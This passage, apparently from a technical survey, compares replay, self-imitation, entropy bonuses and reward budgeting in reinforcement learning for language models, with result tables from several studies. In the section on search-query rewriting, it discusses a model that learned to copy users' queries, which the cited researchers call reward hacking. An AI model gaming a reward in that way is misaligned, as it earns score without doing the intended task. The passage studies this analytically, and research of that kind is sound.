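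Plain self-imitation made it harder for the model to change. Early in training, the buffer held only a few successes, and the model overfitted to them. Entropy collapsed, and exploration did not recover.

The SPEAR method changes what it rewards during training. Early on, the model earns extra reward for using tools, and imitation has little weight. Later, the tool reward shrinks and the weight on imitation grows. Both schedules matter. When the tool reward stayed constant, the model made more and more tool calls until it ran out of space for its final answer, and its accuracy dropped.

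SPEAR also subtracts the median of recent group averages from each stored reward, so an old success counts for 0.7 when that median is 0.3 but only 0.1 when it is 0.9. A third change excludes some tokens that the model is overconfident about.

The table shows success rates by model size, in billions of parameters. The baseline is GRPO, with additional tuning for the mathematics tests.

| Task and model size | Baseline | With self-imitation | With self-imitation and tool reward |
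|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text, 1.5 | 72.8 | 77.3 | 88.9 |
| Household tasks in text, 7 | 77.6 | 90.6 | 85.2 |
| Online shopping, 1.5 | 56.8 | 74.2 | 77.5 |
| Online shopping, 7 | 66.1 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| AIME 2024, 32 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2025, 32 | 54.0 | 56.9 | 60.1 |

Self-imitation helped a lot on the household and shopping tasks, where these models began with success rates below 15% and rare successes were valuable. On AIME 2024, it lowered the score in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, although it raised the AIME 2025 score in all four. The researchers attribute the drop to imitating solutions with many tool calls, which made the number of calls grow quickly and training unstable. The larger model also did better on household tasks without the tool reward.

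The self-imitation in this table is the researchers' improved version, so the table doesn't show how much plain replay would have hurt performance. They acknowledge that, like return weighting, their method can treat lucky successes as skilled ones when tools are unreliable.

### Recent successes as a reference for variety

Stored answers can also preserve variety. In *DyJR* (2026), the researchers keep recent correct answers but give the model no additional reward for repeating them. Instead, they record the probability of each token at the time the model wrote it, and penalize the model when that probability changes. If u is a token's current probability divided by its old one, the penalty is

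u × ln u − (u + 1) × ln((u + 1)/2)

The penalty is 0 when the probability hasn't changed, 0.17 when it has doubled and 0.43 when it has fallen to a tenth. If the first token of an unusual solution had a probability of 10% when the model wrote it, and training has since reduced this to 1%, the penalty pushes it back toward 10% but no further. If the first token of a common solution has risen from 50% to 90%, the penalty pushes it down a little. Ordinary replay, by contrast, keeps making a stored answer more likely as long as its advantage is positive.

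The buffer holds answers from at most the last eight training steps. In the first 20 steps, it admits up to 20% of new answers, because the model's choices narrow fastest then. After that, the limit is 5%. It takes correct answers first from questions where all eight of the model's attempts succeeded, then from questions with seven successes, and so on until it reaches the limit. With 4,096 new answers per step, the 5% limit admits about 205, which is all the answers to about 26 fully solved questions. Later in training, the buffer therefore probably contains mostly answers to questions the model already solves reliably. It preserves different ways of solving those questions more than it keeps rare correct answers to hard ones.

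The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores over six mathematics tests. GRPO scored 29.8, RLEP 31.8 and the new method 34.1, each averaged over three runs. RLEP therefore beat GRPO in another group's experiment too, though by only two points.

The table separates how answers are chosen from how they are used. In one column, the model trains on the stored answers as additional scored examples, with a correction for the age of the policy that generated them. In the other, the penalty uses the answers as its reference.

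| Answers admitted to the buffer | Additional scored examples | Reference for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Only from questions with all attempts correct | 30.1 | 30.4 |
| Those first, then from less reliably solved questions | 32.6 | 34.1 |

Filling the buffer with enough answers mattered more than how the model used them. The penalty added 1.5 points with the better buffer and 0.3 with the worse one. All the scores except 34.1 come from single runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

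Old answers were also less useful. Extending the buffer from 8 steps to 16, 32 and 64 lowered the score to 32.9, 31.7 and 30.9. With the stricter admission rule, however, extending it from 8 to 32 steps raised the score from 30.4 to 31.3. Older answers help when the buffer has too few answers, but recent ones are better when it is full.

To measure variety directly, the researchers had each model write 16 solutions to each of 50 problems, and another language model grouped the solutions by mathematical approach. Before reinforcement learning, the model used at least two approaches on 78% of the problems. That share fell to 12% after GRPO and 58% after the new method, so training reduced variety even without replay. The count includes approaches that led to wrong answers, so part of the decline may be useful. But a model that uses one approach per problem has few alternatives when that approach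 fails.

### Raising entropy is not enough

In the *DyJR* experiments, GRPO scored 29.7 with an entropy bonus, almost the same as without it. This suggests that falling entropy did not cause the model to stop improving.

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high entropy early in training has a lasting benefit. The researchers trained three copies of a model for 500 steps, one with plain GRPO and two with different entropy bonuses, and then trained all three with plain GRPO for another 500. The bonuses raised entropy, but once they were removed, those two models went back to behaving like the plain one and reached no better final accuracy. The experiment shows that high early entropy doesn't have a lasting benefit by itself, probably because a model's answers can be varied and still wrong.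 A bonus kept in place for longer might have worked better.

Jia and colleagues instead examine how strongly training favours a better answer over a worse one. When training includes a penalty of weight β for leaving the original model, the best policy multiplies the original odds between the two answers by e^κ, where

κ = (reward of the better answer − reward of the worse answer) / β

The exact solution for XQCfD, the robot agent that stays near its demonstrations, has the same form. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.001, κ is 1,000, and the policy almost never gives the worse answer. Real training stops far short of that policy, but κ indicates how strongly training favors the better answer.

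The researchers tried κ values of 5,000, 2,000 and 200. Models with a higher κ stopped improving sooner, but the lowest κ made learning so slow that the final accuracy was worse. The value of κ should therefore be high when correct answers are rare and lower once they are common.

Their method, reward budgeting, gives each question a fixed total reward and splits it among the correct answers. If only one of 16 answers is correct, it gets the whole budget, and if eight are correct, each gets an eighth. Suppose an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. With the usual reward of 1 per correct answer, the advantages of the correct answers add up to 0.94 when one is correct and 4 when eight are, so the model learns about four times as much from the question it already gets right half the time. With a budget of 1, the totals are 0.94 and 0.5, so the single correct answer counts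 for almost twice as much as the eight combined.

In comparisons with different models and baseline algorithms, reward budgeting raised accuracy by up to 12.5 points on AMC 2023 and 10 points on AIME 2024 and 2025. Entropy often fell while accuracy rose, which is more evidence that low entropy isn't always a problem. The method addresses weighting failures without storing anything, but it has no reward to split if none of the 16 answers is correct.

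### When an adequate answer earns nothing

Replay may have helped in RLEP because answers were scored only as right or wrong. Every stored answer earned the highest possible reward, so the buffer could not fill with answers that earned a small reward but led away from better ones. The same was true in the Animal-AI arenas.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because SPEAR's mathematics agent was also rewarded mainly for correct final answers, and plain replay still trapped it. A correct answer can come from a mediocre method. Suppose reasoning in text solves 40% of questions, while writing code solves 5% at first and would solve 60% after practice. Each success with text earns the full reward of 1, but a model that copies those successes stays at 40%. Text is a distractor for the policy as a whole, even though no single stored answer could have scored higher.

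The two experiments also differed in other ways. RLEP's answers came from a fully trained model, while the agent's came from its first clumsy attempts. RLEP limited replay to two of every 18 answers, and its model did not have to learn to use a tool. None of these studies changed only the scoring rule, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from scoring.

### Copying a search query

With graded scores, a mediocre answer still earns some reward. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries so that a search system finds better documents. The reward ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. When they reproduced earlier training methods, the model usually learned to repeat the user's query word for word.

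Copying the original query was a good choice at first. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663 on average, while an untrained model's rewrites scored 0.637. One reason is that the search system had been trained on similar benchmarks, so even a sensible change of wording could lower a query's score. One of the earlier methods also instructed the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one.

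Better rewrites were possible, since a larger model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.712 without special training. An earlier reinforcement-learning method scored 0.668 on HotpotQA, barely better than copying the query. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, it scored 0.3676, while the unchanged queries scored 0.3677.

Wang and colleagues gave the model five rewriting strategies to choose from, such as splitting a question into parts or adding details about a person. They also changed the instructions and applied a small penalty whenever the output was identical to the input. The table shows the effect of the last two changes on HotpotQA, with the strategies already in place.

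| Training condition | Share of queries rewritten | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the query if no better one exists | 51% | 0.671 |
| Instruction that encourages rewriting | 95% | 0.694 |
| The same instruction and a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

Changing the instructions accounted for the entire improvement. The penalty for copying removed nearly all the remaining copies, but the score fell slightly, and the researchers suspect that some queries were already as good as possible. A permanent imitation penalty has the same problem in reverse. A penalty for copying is useful while it makes the model try alternatives, but if it stays in place, it also punishes correct copies.

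The researchers call copying the query reward hacking, which usually means earning a high score without doing the task. But here the score was accurate, because an unchanged query does find useful documents. Copying is closer to the apples in the maze. There was no replay buffer, so the trap came from ordinary training on the model's own recent attempts.

### An exhausted family of ideas

Graded scores can also narrow the range of ideas a model proposes. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained models to suggest improvements to software, based on records of past changes. Another model, the verifier, predicted how useful each suggestion would be, and this prediction was the reward. One dataset came from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The suggestions fell into five families, such as changes to the optimizer (the procedure that updates the network's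 weights) or to attention (the part of the network that relates tokens to one another).

After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the most common family in each set of eight suggestions made up 62% of them on average, up from 42% before. The wording stayed varied, and token entropy fell only from 2.11 to 1.94, but entropy over the five families fell by 24%. A bonus for token entropy didn't help on this dataset, where the largest family's share was 64%.

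The model's suggestions also got worse. On 23 test questions with a known answer, the number of times its top suggestion belonged to a family that had worked fell from nine before GRPO to five afterwards. In one case, the contest had accepted a basic change to the optimizer that saved about four minutes of a 29-minute run, but the model trained with GRPO made eight suggestions, five about attention and none about the optimizer.

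A more accurate verifier made the narrowing worse. Zou and colleagues added random noise to the verifier's scores to create three versions, which ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time. The largest family's final share was 49.1%, 58.8% and 62.5% respectively. With a noisy verifier, an idea from a rare family sometimes wins by chance, which keeps that family in use. An accurate verifier consistently rewards the family with the best immediate results.

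The researchers then simulated 30 rounds of improvement. They sorted the real gains from past changes within each family. In each round, the program picked a family using the trained model's probabilities and collected that family's next unused gain. With GRPO, the program spent an average of nine rounds on families that had no gains left, and the gains totaled 197.2. With the researchers' own method, the gains totaled 246.5.

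That method labels every idea with its family and lowers the rewards for ideas from families that usually score well, but exempts the best idea from each family in the group, so only the weaker variations on a popular idea lose reward. On the contest data, the largest family's share dropped to 34%, and the top suggestion belonged to a successful family in ten of the 23 cases.

The simulation probably exaggerates the trap. Its probabilities stay fixed, so the program keeps picking a family even after that family has returned nothing several times. In actual use, the model sees a list of recent changes and can react to them, and more training could lower the reward for ideas that no longer work. The narrowing was also milder on a third dataset, about making a compiler faster, where GRPO raised the largest family's share only from 23% to 26%. The result is still a useful warning, because neither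 the training reward nor token entropy would have revealed the problem.

### Copying from the prompt

A language model can also copy past answers without any change to its weights. Developers often put an agent's earlier attempts and their rewards into the prompt and expect the model to repeat good attempts and avoid bad ones. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this.

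The experiment used programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. For each problem, a model with nine billion parameters received ten of its own attempts in its prompt. The model then wrote 500 new programs under each condition. A new program counted as a repeat if it had the same structure as an old one, apart from superficial details. The table shows the percentage of repeats.

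| Prompt | Repeats of the lowest-reward attempt | Repeats of the highest-reward attempt | Repeats of any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7 | 1.1 | 16.3 |
| With the ten attempts | 3.1 | 1.8 | 34.3 |
| With the attempts and their rewards | 2.5 | 3.0 | 30.5 |
| With the attempts, all marked 0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | about 27 |
| With rewards and an instruction to try something different | 2.4 | 2.3 | about 30 |
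| With written summaries instead of the attempts | 0.5 | 1.9 | about 12 |

With only the problem in the prompt, the model reproduced one of the ten programs 16.3% of the time, because it tends to write similar programs anyway. Showing it the programs doubled that rate. The model became more than four times as likely to reproduce the worst program, but less than twice as likely to reproduce the best.

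Adding the true rewards raised the repeat rate of the best attempt and lowered that of the worst. The model then repeated the best attempt only slightly more often than the worst, which it still repeated more than three times as often as it would have without seeing it. Replacing the best attempt's reward with the lowest one cut its repeat rate from 3.0% to 1.6%. The rewards therefore affect what the model repeats, but much less than the presence of the program does. Position had a larger effect than either, since moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised its repeat rate to 13.2%.

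Reinforcement learning makes a failed answer less likely by giving it a negative advantage, but putting that answer in a prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it, even when it is labeled with a reward of 0. An agent that fills its prompt with failures in order to learn from them may therefore try fewer new things. Summaries avoided this because they described the earlier attempts without giving the model a program to copy.

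Kwon and colleagues also asked whether the rewards improved the answers. Six models each worked on 60 programming problems, giving 360 combinations. In only 14 of these, the model did better with the true rewards than it did with random rewards, with reversed rewards and with no past attempts. In 133, past attempts helped, but random or reversed rewards worked at least as well as the true ones. In the other 213, past attempts didn't help.

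These are solid results for the models tested, but all six were fairly small or inexpensive, and the researchers measured repeats in only one. Larger models might respond more strongly to rewards. The experiment also doesn't show how much the repetition hurt, since repeating a good program is sensible.

### Replaying rare positions

One way to use past experience without encouraging repetition is to return to unusual situations and continue from there. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that play text-based games, such as negotiations and card games. It improves the model's prompt without changing its weights. The method runs a tournament between several versions of the prompt and keeps the best ones. The model also writes lessons from finished games, and the program adds some of these to later prompts.

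The program stores the opening moves of past games and starts 40% of new games from one of the resulting positions. It picks a position with probability proportional to 1/n^0.6, where n is how often the position has occurred. A position that has occurred once is about 16 times as likely to be picked as one that has occurred 100 times. DTSIL, the Montezuma's Revenge method that follows stored routes, uses 1/√n, which favors rare positions slightly less and gives a ratio of 10.

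The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, won with different parts of the method.

| Game | Tournament | Tournament and replay | Tournament and lessons | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation over two dollars | 24.7% | 32.0% | 48.7% | 52.4% |
| Kuhn poker | 54.7% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 55.6% |
| Briscola, an Italian card game | 2.0% | 38.7% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| Average | 27.1% | 41.6% | 48.1% | 50.2% |

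Replay raised the average win rate by 14.5 points without the written lessons but by only 2.1 points with them. Most of the 14.5-point gain came from Briscola, a game the model almost never won with its standard prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step also raised its Briscola win rate, from 0.3% to 30.4%, so replay may have helped it past a basic weakness that other changes also fix. In Kuhn poker, which has few possible positions, replay made no clear difference.

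The comparison adds replay as a single component, so it doesn't separate the effect of preferring rare positions from the benefit of starting mid-game, which also helped the Backplay agents. The written lessons mattered more. They record what the model learned from a game without showing it moves to copy, and Kwon and colleagues found that such summaries did not increase repetition.
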